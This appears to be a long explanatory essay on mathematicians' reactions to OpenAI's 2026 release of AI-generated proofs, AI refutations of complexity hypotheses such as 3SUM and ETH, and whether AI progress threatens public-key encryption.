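The group doesn't seem to have published a verdict on the release by early December. Hairer had worried about publicity, but OpenAI's wording was fairly careful, since it said only that it had "drawn on" the group's advice. Aaronson went further and wrote that OpenAI had released the results "on the recommendation of" the group, which leaves out the group's opening request. Jerome Buzzi had doubted the whole exercise from the start. In a comment under Hairer's post, he pointed out that AI companies could easily have hired academic mathematicians to help them meet academic standards if they had been interested.

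### "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done"

The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) condemned the release the next day, and Tao published its statement as a guest post on his blog. AHM (2026) wrote, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." It accused OpenAI of ignoring the central point of the group's advice, called the release of over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power", and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

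Many people on social media mocked the first of those sentences. Aaronson imagined the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy receiving Srinivasa Ramanujan's 1913 letter and asking the self-taught Indian genius who had told him to prove all those bizarre identities. Nobody commissions most mathematics, so the sentence is a poor objection. But Hardy brought Ramanujan to Cambridge and could ask him questions for years, while mathematicians can't question the model that wrote these proofs.

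Aaronson argued that demanding AI companies leave open problems alone is untenable for three reasons. First, nobody had explained how this would serve the public rather than mathematicians' careers. Second, mathematical problems are there for anyone to solve, even "a hated corporation". Third, nobody could enforce such a rule once anyone with an AI subscription has the same abilities.

Later events support the third reason. In November, a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made in 2009. Quanta Magazine reports that Aaronson had mixed feelings about the proof. The same month, a mathematician working with Anthropic's models resolved the Riemann hypothesis. If OpenAI alone had withheld its results, other companies would probably have solved many of its 372 problems before long.

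But a norm can be useful even if nobody can enforce it. Mathematicians mostly cite each other properly without anyone forcing them to. And AHM was asking mathematicians to withdraw their own help, which each is free to do.

The first reason is harder for AHM to answer. AHM appealed to the public interest and to norms that keep mathematics trustworthy, so Aaronson was unfair if he meant "no one should spoil our fun" as a summary of its position. But AHM didn't identify any harm to people outside mathematics. Aaronson agreed that mathematicians should press AI companies to behave better, though he thought it much more important to press them on the pace of AI progress and on preventing a catastrophe.

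András Juhász of Oxford made a related argument two weeks later in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He admitted that he too feared for mathematicians' jobs, but thought many recent statements confused this fear with the purpose of research. He wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, and doesn't think that requires keeping problems unsolved.

### Henry Wilton's objections

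Henry Wilton's case on Proofs and Prompts is stronger than AHM's because he explains what mathematicians lose. They built up their open problems over decades or centuries, and use them to organise their fields, measure progress and set long-term goals. In his view, the problems are valuable because mathematicians made them so. Anyone may be entitled to solve one, but a company that solves hundreds in one evening takes away something many others were using.

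Some fields lost more of their open problems than others. Most of the 500 leading problems on the list that Leech and colleagues used remained open after the release, but Xiaolei Wu's field lost almost all of its major ones. New theorems also raise new questions, though a field may take years to agree on which are worth pursuing.

Wilton called the release a tsunami that mathematicians had no time to prepare for. OpenAI had written on 21 September that it was discussing how to help the field "prepare and adapt", but it published everything fifteen days later. It could have named the solved problems straight away and released the papers over several months. Researchers would have known which problems to drop, and specialists could have read a few proofs at a time. But everyone would have had to take OpenAI's word for the proofs it had not yet released, and some of its proofs turned out to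 need repairs.

Wilton also objected that OpenAI named no authors, which he thought implied that mathematics is no longer a human endeavour. The company had no good option. The advisory group's standards require an author to understand the argument, verify it and take responsibility for it. Nobody at OpenAI could have done that for hundreds of papers, so listing employees as authors would have been misleading.

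The same dispute had come up in August, when OpenAI wanted to credit Astra. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* quotes a private message from one of the Leiden Declaration's authors, who found it "very clever and extremely political" of OpenAI's staff to take all the responsibility and none of the credit. The advisory group asked for the model's name, but not a human author, on papers that nobody understands. That seems the most honest solution, as long as a reader who finds a mistake can reach somebody who will deal with it.

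Wilton argued that OpenAI had made it impossible for mathematicians to digest the papers by not submitting them to journals. That is too strong, because specialists unpacked the quasi-Riemann proof within two weeks without a journal's help. Submitting all 722 papers might also have done more harm than good. With two referees per paper, journals would have needed 1,444 reports. Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* reported that in June journals were already receiving more AI proofs than they could vet.

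He had a stronger case when he complained that OpenAI hadn't explained how it selected its problems. The advisory group had asked for that information.

His last objection was that OpenAI profits from models that learned to reason by copying reasoning mathematicians had made freely available through the open access movement. The exchange is lopsided while mathematicians' papers are open and the model is closed, even if open access is meant to include companies. Of the advisory group's requests, funding and access to the models come closest to giving mathematicians something in return.

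If mathematicians feel cheated, they may also share less. Сизов describes the fear that an AI company could notice a promising approach and spend tens of millions of dollars to reach the proof before the people who thought of the approach. Some mathematicians already wonder whether OpenAI has trained its models on the work they did with Codex, its coding tool. If they respond by keeping their ideas secret, that will hurt other mathematicians and eventually AI companies, whose models learn from what people publish.

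### A model that nobody else can run

A Lean certificate is equally reliable whoever or whatever wrote the proof, so the model being closed is no reason to doubt a certified theorem. But that does make OpenAI's claims about the model hard to test.

Scientists normally test such a claim by repeating the experiment. This matters especially for language models, because the same model can solve a problem on one run and fail on the next, as Astra did with some of the Erdős conjectures. Someone with access to the October model could run a prompt twenty times and count the successes. She could also choose her own problems to see whether the model's success rate depended on OpenAI's choice of questions.

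Access would also make it easier to rule out human help. When some entrants in February's First Proof round seemed to have had such help, Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, asked in Scientific American how anyone could judge "how much is human and how much is AI". For the October results, outsiders can check for human hints only in the ten prompts that OpenAI chose to publish.

In June, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* warned against announcing results without the information needed to evaluate them. It also objected to companies using particular mathematical tasks as a misleading measure of how well their products reason in general. That criticism also applies to the October release, although OpenAI gave outsiders much more to work with by reporting hundreds of results and the total number of attempts than it would have by announcing a single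 success. TechSpot similarly called the release a broader test of the model than the heavily funded Navier–Stokes effort.

By December, other companies' systems had also solved famous open problems, so the October model was no longer needed to show that AI could do so. But outsiders still couldn't measure how often this model succeeds or how much its prompts help. OpenAI could make that possible without releasing the model by letting an independent group choose the problems, watch the runs and publish every failure.

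### Credit and publication rules

The Leiden Declaration, which is four months older than the release, is still the main statement that mathematical societies have backed. Sixteen mathematicians published it, and more than 130 people had signed by then, according to Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and the London Mathematical Society publicised it, highlighting its concerns about unreliable results and proper attribution. The declaration is voluntary, like the advisory group's recommendations. It is unclear whether any society or journal has adopted binding rules since October.

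OpenAI set its own protocols for citing and revising the papers in this release. They help readers cite the right version, but they don't settle who deserves credit for the ideas. Trombetti writes that when an AI system produces a proof after hundreds of prompts, the people with a claim to credit might include whoever chose the problem, designed the prompts, guided the search or picked the final argument. One person may do all of this, or several may share it.

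Other proposals are about disclosure. In Proofs and Prompts' *What AI can do for math* (4 December 2026), Alice Barbora Tumpach states that she used a basic language model to correct her English. She thinks every mathematical paper should also disclose the resources its author had, and gives her own as an example. Her permanent job is not in the country where her family lives, so she holds a temporary position in her family's country on a competitive scholarship. She has no professional AI account. With such a disclosure, a hiring committee could avoid comparing her output directly with that of someone who has unlimited access to the best models.

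A journal could require this by rejecting papers that leave it out. That would affect mathematicians, who need publications to get jobs, far more than OpenAI, which published 722 papers without submitting them to any journal.

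## Did any of the new theorems weaken the assumptions behind encryption?

Nobody has published a way to use any theorem in the October release to read encrypted messages or forge signatures. But in the same month, AI systems refuted three well-known hypotheses that certain problems are hard, and encryption depends on similar unproved hypotheses. One of the refutations came out of work on cryptography.

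### What encryption depends on

RSA depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Many newer systems depend on the discrete logarithm problem, which involves finding an exponent from a remainder. For example, dividing 3¹¹ by 17 leaves a remainder of 7, which is quick to work out. Recovering the exponent 11 from the 7 is also easy here, because there are only 16 exponents to try. Nobody has published an efficient way for ordinary computers to recover the exponent when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

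Elliptic-curve systems use the same idea but combine points on a curve instead of multiplying numbers, which allows shorter keys. One of them, ECDSA, authorises Bitcoin payments. Roberts (2026) reported in *A 'Mathpocalypse' is freaking out cyber and finance experts* that a Bitcoin researcher had raised the possibility that someone could soon crack it. Roberts added that OpenAI's documents describe no new way to hack computers and don't bring forward the day when quantum computers can break today's encryption.

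Many post-quantum systems depend on lattice problems. In one such problem, you know a set of long, skewed steps that generate a grid, and you have to find the grid point closest to a given point. You can do this by eye in two dimensions, but nobody knows an efficient method in several hundred dimensions, even with a quantum computer.

Nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard. Their solutions are all easy to check, so a proof that one of them has no polynomial-time method would also prove that P ≠ NP. Cryptographers trust the problems because many people have spent decades looking for an efficient method without finding one.

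### Some keys or almost every key

Complexity theorists usually call a problem hard if every fast method fails on at least some inputs, which is known as worst-case hardness. Encryption needs average-case hardness, meaning that a randomly chosen key is almost always hard to break.

It is easy to find a factor of most large numbers, because about 73% of whole numbers are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. RSA users avoid these easy cases by multiplying two large random primes, and as far as anyone knows, nearly all such products are hard to factor.

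If somebody found a method that broke one key in a hundred and was useless against the rest, the problem would still be hard in the worst case, but 100,000 out of ten million people with keys would be exposed. A proof that a problem is NP-hard is therefore not enough to show that encryption based on it is safe.

Lattice problems have an advantage here. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai proved that solving random cases of one lattice problem is at least as hard as solving every case of a related one. But nobody has proved that the related problem is hard.

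### From 2 to 1.9992

A running time can also improve in theory without making any practical difference. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, as −7, 2 and 5 do. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers. In October the exponent fell from 2 to 1.9992.

For a list of a billion numbers, n² is 10¹⁸, and n^1.9992 is about 1.6% less. The saving doesn't reach half until the list has about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. This assumes that a step takes equally long in both methods. If each step of the new method took ten times as long, it would catch up with the old one at about 10¹²⁵⁰ numbers.

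An attack can be serious even if it still takes exponential time. In July, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that was not in use. According to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the attack is still exponential but roughly halves the scheme's bits of security. Going from 128 bits to 64, for example, would divide the work of an attack by about 18 billion billion.

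### Why the October theorems don't help an attacker

The quasi-Riemann theorem gives information about how many primes there are in a range, but an attacker trying to break RSA needs to know which two primes somebody multiplied. It may sound the most threatening of the new theorems because RSA uses primes. Attackers also didn't need a proof to try any factoring method that worked only if the Riemann hypothesis was true, because they could run it and check the answer by multiplying. The same goes for the version about Dirichlet L-functions and for the full proofs in November.

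The release also includes theorems about elliptic curves. Those on the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture are about solutions in fractions, but ECDSA works with remainders after division by a fixed prime. Its curve therefore has only finitely many points, which computers can already count quickly. ECDSA's security depends on the difficulty of finding how many times somebody combined a point with itself, and these theorems don't address that problem.

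The Unique Games theorem shows that certain approximation problems are NP-hard, so it rules out fast algorithms for them (unless P = NP) rather than supplying any. It also doesn't make encryption safer, because the main public-key systems don't rely on problems known to be NP-hard.

L = BPL does not make secret keys predictable, even though keys come from random bits. The theorem is about doing without coin flips in calculations that use very little memory, where nobody is trying to guess the flips. A key has to be unpredictable to an opponent who can use as much memory as she can get.

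RSA users and attackers both multiply large numbers, so faster multiplication would help both, but the new method is no faster for numbers of the size they use.

Aaronson knew of no "direct practical implications" of any of the results and noted that cryptography was conspicuously absent from the release. This absence is hard to interpret because OpenAI may not have given the model any cryptography problems. Aaronson's sources told him that AI companies had discreetly started to investigate whether their newest models could break important cryptographic systems.

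### 3SUM and shortest paths

On 5 October, the evening before OpenAI's release, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) posted *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. An internal Anthropic model had found the main algorithm, and the two researchers simplified and extended it. Anthropic later certified the main results in Lean.

APSP, or all-pairs shortest paths, is the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, such as the towns on a road map. The textbook methods take about n³ steps for n towns. Over several decades, researchers had made both APSP and 3SUM somewhat faster, but never by enough to lower the exponent. The 3SUM and APSP hypotheses were that nobody ever could. The new exponents are 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP.

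Complexity theorists used the two hypotheses to explain why they were stuck on many other problems. They would show, by an argument called a reduction, that a faster method for some problem would also give a faster method for 3SUM or APSP, and conclude that the problem was probably hard. If somebody does find a faster method for that problem, the reduction turns it into a faster method for 3SUM or APSP, which is what happened here.

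The other problem is about networks, but you can think of it as matching people to jobs. Suppose there are N people, N jobs and a much smaller number D of skills. For each pair on a long list of person–job pairs, you want to count the skills that the person has and the job needs. Checking each pair separately takes D steps. A fast method for multiplying tables of numbers gives the answers for all N² pairs at about one step each, but most of those pairs aren't on the list.

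Claude's algorithm starts from a multiplication method that Coppersmith published in 1982. The method splits the calculation into branches, and the algorithm skips every branch that leads only to unneeded answers. Alman and Vassilevska Williams prove that it skips enough branches to take fewer than N² steps in total. They had tried the same approach with other multiplication methods, without success.

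The simplest version of their theorem requires the number of people, N, to be at least D¹⁸, where D is the number of skills. With 16 skills, that means at least 4.7 × 10²¹ people. They call the algorithms "potentially impractical in their current form" because the hidden constants are enormous, but expect that the exponents can be reduced further.

Several other hypotheses were disproved at the same time, and dozens of problems now have slightly faster algorithms, including packing a knapsack and comparing two tree-shaped structures, such as folded RNA molecules. For other problems, researchers have found no faster algorithm but have lost their evidence that the problems are hard. For example, the best known method for deciding whether any three of n points in the plane lie on a line still takes about n² steps, but researchers can no longer cite 3SUM as the reason. The hypotheses about finding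 four or more numbers that add up to zero are still open.

None of the new theorems affects RSA, elliptic-curve or lattice-based encryption. Computers could already solve 3SUM and APSP in polynomial time, so no deployed system relied on either problem being infeasible to solve.

The work did begin with cryptography, though, when an Anthropic employee asked the model to verify and improve some theoretical constructions. These rely on it being hard, in the average case, to find a small group of nodes in a network where the numbers on the connections between them add up to zero. The model instead found a faster way to solve that problem, first for average cases and then for all cases. It used 16 million output tokens and had no human input.

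This is the clearest case from October of a result that weakened an assumption made for encryption, but the change is small. For groups of three nodes, the exponent falls from 3 to 2.9983. Constructions of this kind are also research ideas that don't protect anyone's data. They give users only a polynomial advantage over an attacker. If the users did a million steps of work, for example, the attacker might need a million million, which a laptop can manage in under an hour.

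### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The third refutation, on 26 October, was a bigger shock to complexity theorists. It concerns 3-SAT, which *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) describes as a puzzle with switches. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The problem is to decide whether some setting of all the switches satisfies every rule. Ten switches have about a thousand settings, and every extra switch doubles the number.

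The best earlier methods took about 1.31ⁿ steps for n switches, compared with 2ⁿ for trying every setting. Further work might have reached 1.2ⁿ or 1.1ⁿ. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that the base cannot go below some limit greater than 1. Refuting it means showing that for every base above 1, some method does better. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) distinguishes this from a weaker form of the hypothesis, which can be refuted only by a single algorithm that eventually beats every such base.

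OpenAI and Anthropic each published such an algorithm, so both forms are false. The number of steps is 2 raised to a power that grows like n log log n/√(log n), which is a fraction of n that shrinks very slowly. With a million switches and the hidden constant set to 1, the power is about 967,000, while older methods already get it down to about 390,000.

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) calculates how large a puzzle must be before the new algorithms beat the best earlier methods. For puzzles with as many rules as switches, Anthropic's published version needs at least about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ rules. Majdoddin's improvements reduce this to about 2⁴²⁰, a number with 127 digits. For 3-SAT in general, the improved figure is about 2 to the power of 8.6 billion. The estimate for OpenAI's algorithm is higher still. Majdoddin also proves that, by the same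 way of calculating, a broad class of algorithms built like Anthropic's can't beat earlier methods on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches, so a practical version would need a different idea. Both companies' papers state that nobody is meant to run the algorithms.

OpenAI handled this result differently from the October release. According to 许, the company asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the effort to understand, check and publish the proof, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. OpenAI neither paid them nor asked them to sign confidentiality agreements. Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the group prepared a clearer one before publication. The group planned to produce a proof that people could read in full, hold an online review by the end of the year and meet in person in 2027.

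### Could the new algorithms find a secret key?

A guess at a secret key is easy to check, so in principle anyone can rewrite the search for the key as a 3-SAT problem. Strassle (2026) generalizes this connection in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*. If a machine can solve a problem by guessing an answer and checking it in t steps, an ordinary computer can solve it without guessing in time subexponential in t.

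But t counts the steps of the check, which usually far outnumber the bits in the key. A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. If checking one takes 100,000 steps, a method whose exponent is a large fraction of 100,000 is far slower than trying every key.

Much smaller increases in the number of variables can also cancel the gain. The refutation gives subexponential algorithms for Vertex Cover, the problem of choosing nodes that touch every connection in a network. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) considers related problems in which the chosen nodes must also be connected to each other. A natural way to write that condition as a logic puzzle uses about n log n variables for n nodes. The extra factor of log n cancels the saving, and no subexponential method for these problems seems to be known.

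Subexponential-time methods for factoring have existed for decades, and RSA users choose keys long enough to resist them.

Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) called the ETH refutation the week's "big news" on their blog *Computational Complexity* on 28 October, and discussed all three hypotheses there on 1 November. No complexity theorist seems to have published an argument that any of the three refutations weakens a deployed cryptosystem.

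### What replaces the hypothesis

Researchers had used ETH to show limits on how fast algorithms for hundreds of other problems can be. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show that most of this work needs only small changes to rely instead on the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. That hypothesis rules out 3-SAT algorithms that run in time 2^(n^0.99), or with any other fixed power below 1 in place of 0.99. The new algorithms are too slow to contradict it.

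One example is the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest tour of n points on a flat map. Under the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), the exponent in an algorithm's running time can't grow more slowly than √n, or n^0.5. Under the older hypothesis, the exponent still can't be as low as n^0.49. Brunner and colleagues also discuss weaker hypotheses to fall back on if that one fails.

The new algorithms also disprove the "strong" version of ETH, which was that the best possible running time approaches 2ⁿ as the rules get longer. This follows because the algorithms work for every fixed rule length. Brunner and colleagues point out that a variant with no limit on rule length is still open.

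### How much should this shake confidence?

The evidence for the refuted hypotheses was much like the evidence for the assumptions behind encryption. In both cases, people had tried for decades to find better algorithms and failed. Now that AI can look for algorithms too, it is reasonable to trust such evidence a little less.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe signs that 3SUM and APSP might have been easier than they looked. If you count only comparisons between sums of a few numbers and treat all other work as free, 3SUM takes only about n(log n)² steps. People also knew how to prove that no three numbers add up to zero in a way that a computer could check in fewer than n² steps. Nobody had found anything similar for satisfiability with rules of any length, so Alman and Vassilevska Williams suggested that refuting the hypotheses about it might require other techniques. Three weeks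 later, a proof using other techniques refuted the strong version of ETH, so an assumption can evidently fail without such signs.

These hypotheses are also more exact than the ones behind encryption. The 3SUM hypothesis was that the exponent is exactly 2, so lowering it by 0.0008 was enough to refute it. Encryption only needs attacks to stay impractical. If somebody finds a slightly faster way to factor, RSA users can switch to longer keys. A large speedup would be much more dangerous, but none of the three refutations gives one at any input size that people use.

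### P versus NP is still open

If P = NP, there are polynomial-time methods for 3-SAT, factoring, discrete logarithms and the lattice problems used in encryption. 许 calls the ETH refutation an important step towards settling whether P = NP, but it brings the running time only slightly closer to polynomial. For a million switches, a method that took n³ steps would need about 2⁶⁰ steps, compared with 2 to the power of 967,000 in the calculation above. Popular AI (2026) likewise wrote in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that the refutation would neither establish that P equals NP nor provide a practical shortcut for every hard problem.

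There is no sign of a proof that P ≠ NP either. An earlier post on Fortnow and Gasarch's blog, *Respect the P v NP Problem*, explains that such a proof has to rule out every possible fast algorithm, including ones nobody has thought of, and that there was no viable approach. In October, Aaronson took some comfort that OpenAI's results did not include a proof of P ≠ NP, "surely not for lack of trying". The proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November settled an algebraic counterpart, but not the original question.

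Even a proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't show that encryption is safe, since factoring could still turn out to be easy.

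## Does skill at proving theorems imply skill at breaking encryption?

The main evidence that encryption is safe is that experts have failed for decades to solve the problems behind it. OpenAI's model had solved hundreds of other problems that experts could not, so experts' failure to solve a problem looked like weaker evidence that it is hard. This inference alarmed people more than any single theorem did.

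Roberts wrote that the release marked the arrival of "a new species of mathematical super-genius", which might find flaws in systems cryptographers had long considered sound. He quoted a security expert at Johns Hopkins University, apparently the cryptographer Matthew Green: "We might lose public key cryptography." The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reported that some leading cryptographers were concerned about where AI's continued progress in mathematics could lead.

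Opinion had changed quickly. In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier still thought that AI "isn't advancing cryptography", though he was more impressed by its ability to find holes in software (*The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, 2026). By September, Pimpale (2026) was warning in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that public-key encryption depends on "shaky math assumptions". In the opening, which the American think tank FAI also published, he grants that most famous open problems have little to do with daily life, but he considers the security of public-key encryption the main exception. The open question is whether two strangers can share a secret over a public channel without giving eavesdroppers an efficient way to read it.

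The events of the autumn support his case. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis went unfound for 167 years, about four times as long as elliptic-curve cryptography has existed. Most experts also wrongly expected Navier–Stokes flows to stay smooth and relied on the three hardness hypotheses that were disproved in October. The search for an attack also suits AI in one way, because a model can test a proposed factoring method on small numbers without a referee or a Lean certificate.

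### A hundred imaginary problems

It helps to treat the inference as a change in a probability. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

Suppose cryptographers have 100 candidate problems for encryption. Fifty of them have an efficient algorithm that nobody has found yet, and the other 50 have none. Experts study all 100 for decades and find 45 of the 50 algorithms, so cryptographers discard those 45 problems. The remaining 55 look equally hard, but 5 of them have an undiscovered efficient algorithm, so the chance that any given one is easy is 5 in 55, or about 9%.

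Now suppose AI's successes persuade people that experts would have found only 35 of the 50 algorithms. Then 65 problems survive, and 15 of them, about 23%, are easy. The risk is two and a half times as high, even though nobody has discovered anything new about any of the problems.

The result also depends on how many easy problems there were to begin with.

| Easy problems at the start | If experts miss 10% of them | If experts miss 30% of them |
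|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 5 of 55 survivors (9%) | 15 of 65 survivors (23%) |
| 10 of 100 | 1 of 91 survivors (1%) | 3 of 93 survivors (3%) |

Two people can therefore agree about what the October release showed and still disagree about whether to worry. Both should roughly triple their estimates, but one ends up at 3% and the other at 23%.

The example also shows how the risk could fall again. If AI searches the 65 surviving problems and finds 10 of the 15 remaining algorithms, cryptographers will discard those 10 problems too. Of the 55 left, 5 are easy, so the chance is back to 9%. Until that search is over, however, anyone relying on one of the 65 has about a 15% chance (10 in 65) of seeing it broken.

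Green made a similar argument in July, in a passage that Willison (2026) quoted. He thought it was an ideal time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis, the study of how to break codes, because many post-quantum systems were still under consideration as standards. Weak systems would fail before many people used them, and people could be more confident in the rest. He made an exception for the case where AI undermined "all of our hard problems altogether". His October remark, if it was his, is about that exception, so it doesn't contradict his July argument.

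This only works if people find out about the failed searches. A cryptographer can't gain confidence from an attempt that a company never mentions.

### When there is nothing to find

In the first version of the example, even a perfect searcher could break only 15 of the 65 problems, because the other 50 have no efficient algorithm.

Someone working on an ordinary conjecture can succeed by proving it or by refuting it, and one of the two is possible except in the rare cases that the usual axioms can't settle. But someone trying to break a cryptosystem succeeds only if an attack exists. She can't expect to prove that there is none, since that would also settle P versus NP.

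For this reason, the model's success rate in October is a poor guide to the danger. By Leech and colleagues' figures, it fully solved about 6% of the 4,000 problems it tried. Its chance of breaking RSA could be zero if factoring is hard, or much higher than 6% if there is a fast method of a kind that the model is good at finding.

### Proving what people already believed

John D. Cook, a consultant in data privacy and applied mathematics, raises a different objection in *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (2026). He argues that proving a widely believed conjecture such as the Riemann hypothesis doesn't break encryption, because the proof only confirms an old idea and an attack needs a new one. He expects finding one to take more creativity than settling a conjecture.

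He is right that a confirmed conjecture is weak evidence that encryption is in danger. If AI proves a statement experts already believed, the experts were right and lacked only the proof. Encryption is in danger if experts are wrong about what is possible, so results that went against expectations are more relevant. About a fifth of the October results were counterexamples, and some of the general arguments are disproofs too. But mathematicians state some conjectures only as tentative guesses, so not every refutation is a surprise.

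His distinction between settling conjectures and finding new ideas is less convincing, because the October release also contains new algorithms. One of them, on Aaronson's list of highlights, estimates how many perfect matchings any network has. A perfect matching splits a group of people into compatible pairs. The model's algorithm uses random choices and runs in polynomial time. Researchers had known how to do this since the early 2000s for networks with two sides, such as workers and jobs, but not for networks in general.

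An attacker would need the same kind of advance, a polynomial-time method where none was known. But the two-sided case had given researchers some reason to hope for a general method, whereas decades of work on factoring have produced no polynomial-time way to break RSA on ordinary computers. The algorithms that refuted the hardness hypotheses in October are better evidence that AI can find methods experts expected not to exist, but their speedups are far too small to threaten encryption.

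Breaking encryption also doesn't necessarily take more creativity than proving a theorem. The 3SUM algorithm started from a multiplication method published in 1982, and a useful attack might also start from existing published work.

### Mathematics and muddle

Some of the assumptions behind encryption give a clever mathematician more to exploit than others. Cook quotes Ian Cassels, who called cryptography "a mixture of mathematics and muddle" and warned that without the muddle, an opponent can use the mathematics against you.

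RSA is built on mathematics, and its basic form preserves multiplication. With a toy key made from 53 × 61 = 3,233, you encrypt a number by raising it to the 17th power and keeping the remainder after division by 3,233. Then 2 becomes 1,752 and 3 becomes 1,211. If you multiply those two results and divide by 3,233, the remainder is 824, which is also what you get by encrypting 6, the product of 2 and 3. Real systems add random padding to the message so that nobody can exploit this pattern, but the underlying structure remains.

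AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data when both sides already share a key, has much less structure. It mixes and replaces bits over many rounds, and encrypted messages don't have simple relationships like the one above. The same is true of hash functions such as SHA-256, which turn a file of any length into a short fingerprint that is practically impossible to reverse. Cook says few people believe that a mathematical breakthrough threatens either. He is less sure about lattice-based systems, which have a lot of structure, and he sees no reason they should be immune to new mathematics.

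Cryptographers can't fix this by adding disorder everywhere, because the owner of the secret key has to be able to undo the scrambling. The public-key designs in wide use all rely on mathematical structure to make that possible.

Another feature of factoring should slightly reduce confidence that it is hard. In *Cryptopocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Ben Recht calls factoring and discrete logarithms "tricky edge-case problems". When a factoring problem is posed as a yes-or-no question, both a "yes" and a "no" have evidence that a computer can check quickly. For example, the factorization 53 × 61 shows that 3,233 has no prime factor below 50, once you have checked that both numbers are prime. Researchers don't expect NP-hard problems to have quickly checkable evidence for "no", so most doubt that factoring is NP-hard. This doesn't make factoring easy, but 3SUM also had such evidence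 for "no" and turned out to be slightly easier than it looked.

### Losing one system or all of them

RSA, elliptic curves and lattices rely on different problems, so a fast way to factor would not by itself break all public-key cryptography. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three has a 10% chance of failing. The probability that all three fail is 0.1% if the failures are independent and 10% if they always happen together.

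The math problems that encryption relies on are certainly not independent. In 1994 Peter Shor found a way for quantum computers to solve both factoring and discrete logarithms with the same basic idea, and an algorithm for ordinary computers might do so too. An AI system good enough to break one problem is also more likely to be good enough to break another, even if the two attacks have nothing in common.

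Green seems to fear the world that the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo called Minicrypt. It is one of five possible worlds he described in 1995, depending on which problems are hard. Public-key encryption is possible in the world he called Cryptomania but not in Minicrypt, where people who already share a secret key can still use it to send messages safely. A mobile phone could still prove its identity to its network, because the operator puts a secret key on the SIM card in advance. But you couldn't safely send your card number to a shop you had never dealt with, unless you both shared a key with somebody you trusted.

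Digital signatures would still be possible in Minicrypt because cryptographers know how to build them from hash functions alone. This matters for cryptocurrencies, which need signatures to show who may spend which coins but don't need to send secret messages between strangers.

### A break without warning

Quantum computers would also break RSA and elliptic curves, but engineers have to build them first. Blockworks' September newsletter, *Can blockchains save the internet?*, points out that hardware improves slowly and in public, so people should have plenty of warning. A mathematical idea for breaking this encryption could come without warning. The newsletter reports no sign of one and adds that some mathematicians doubt it will come soon.

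Recht is the most dismissive of the sceptics. On 1 December he called talk of AI companies cracking encryption irresponsible rumour-mongering, and pointed out that people still use RSA 32 years after Shor's discovery. That is a fair argument against panic about quantum computers, but it is less reassuring about AI. Shor's method needs a quantum computer that nobody has built on the necessary scale, while a fast algorithm for ordinary computers would run on machines that attackers already own.

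An attacker who learned to break Bitcoin's signatures might also keep it secret. Roberts passes on an argument from the technology show TBPN that a huge theft would destroy the value of the stolen coins, so the thief would do better to take small amounts that look like ordinary hacking. The absence of a spectacular theft would then be weak evidence that the signatures are safe.

AI companies could also withhold results on cryptography. OpenAI's October release included none, which would be reassuring if the company had tried its model on cryptography and failed, but it might have succeeded and kept the results secret. In *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, Birch (2026) looked on 22 October for public evidence that AI had made progress on the mathematics needed to break encryption and found "some, but not yet where it matters most".

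In late November, Cook still cited his point about new ideas as a reason to doubt that the companies were hiding an attack on public-key cryptography. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The earlier lack of public results in cryptography was therefore never good evidence that AI was bad at it.

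### Bunker mode

Cryptocurrency owners were among the first to discuss precautions. Roberts explains that a bank can usually reverse a fraudulent payment, but nobody can reverse one on a blockchain, the public ledger that records who owns which coins.

The day after the release, Justin Drake, a senior researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, proposed that cryptocurrency owners "calmly begin planning for 'bunker mode'". *Initiate 'bunker mode' to protect crypto from AI, says Justin Drake* (Wise, 2026) reports his prediction that AI would break elliptic-curve cryptography within months. He wanted owners to move most of their coins to new addresses that had never signed a transaction, with the biggest holders, such as the exchange Binance, going first. Drake had already spent months warning about quantum computers.

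The idea is sound as far as it goes. A new Bitcoin address of the usual kind shows the public only a hash of the owner's public key. Somebody who could work out a secret key from a public key would have nothing to start from, because she would first have to reverse the hash. In Cook's terms, the owner relies on muddle for as long as the coins stay put. (One newer type of Bitcoin address shows the public key itself, so it wouldn't help.)

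The protection ends when the owner spends anything, because the transaction reveals the public key. So Drake wants owners to use these coins only in an emergency, and then to immediately move the whole balance to another unused address. An exchange could keep its reserves this way, but not the money it pays out to customers every day. Drake admits that "exiting bunker mode safely will require post-AI cryptography", which Bitcoin and similar blockchains haven't adopted.

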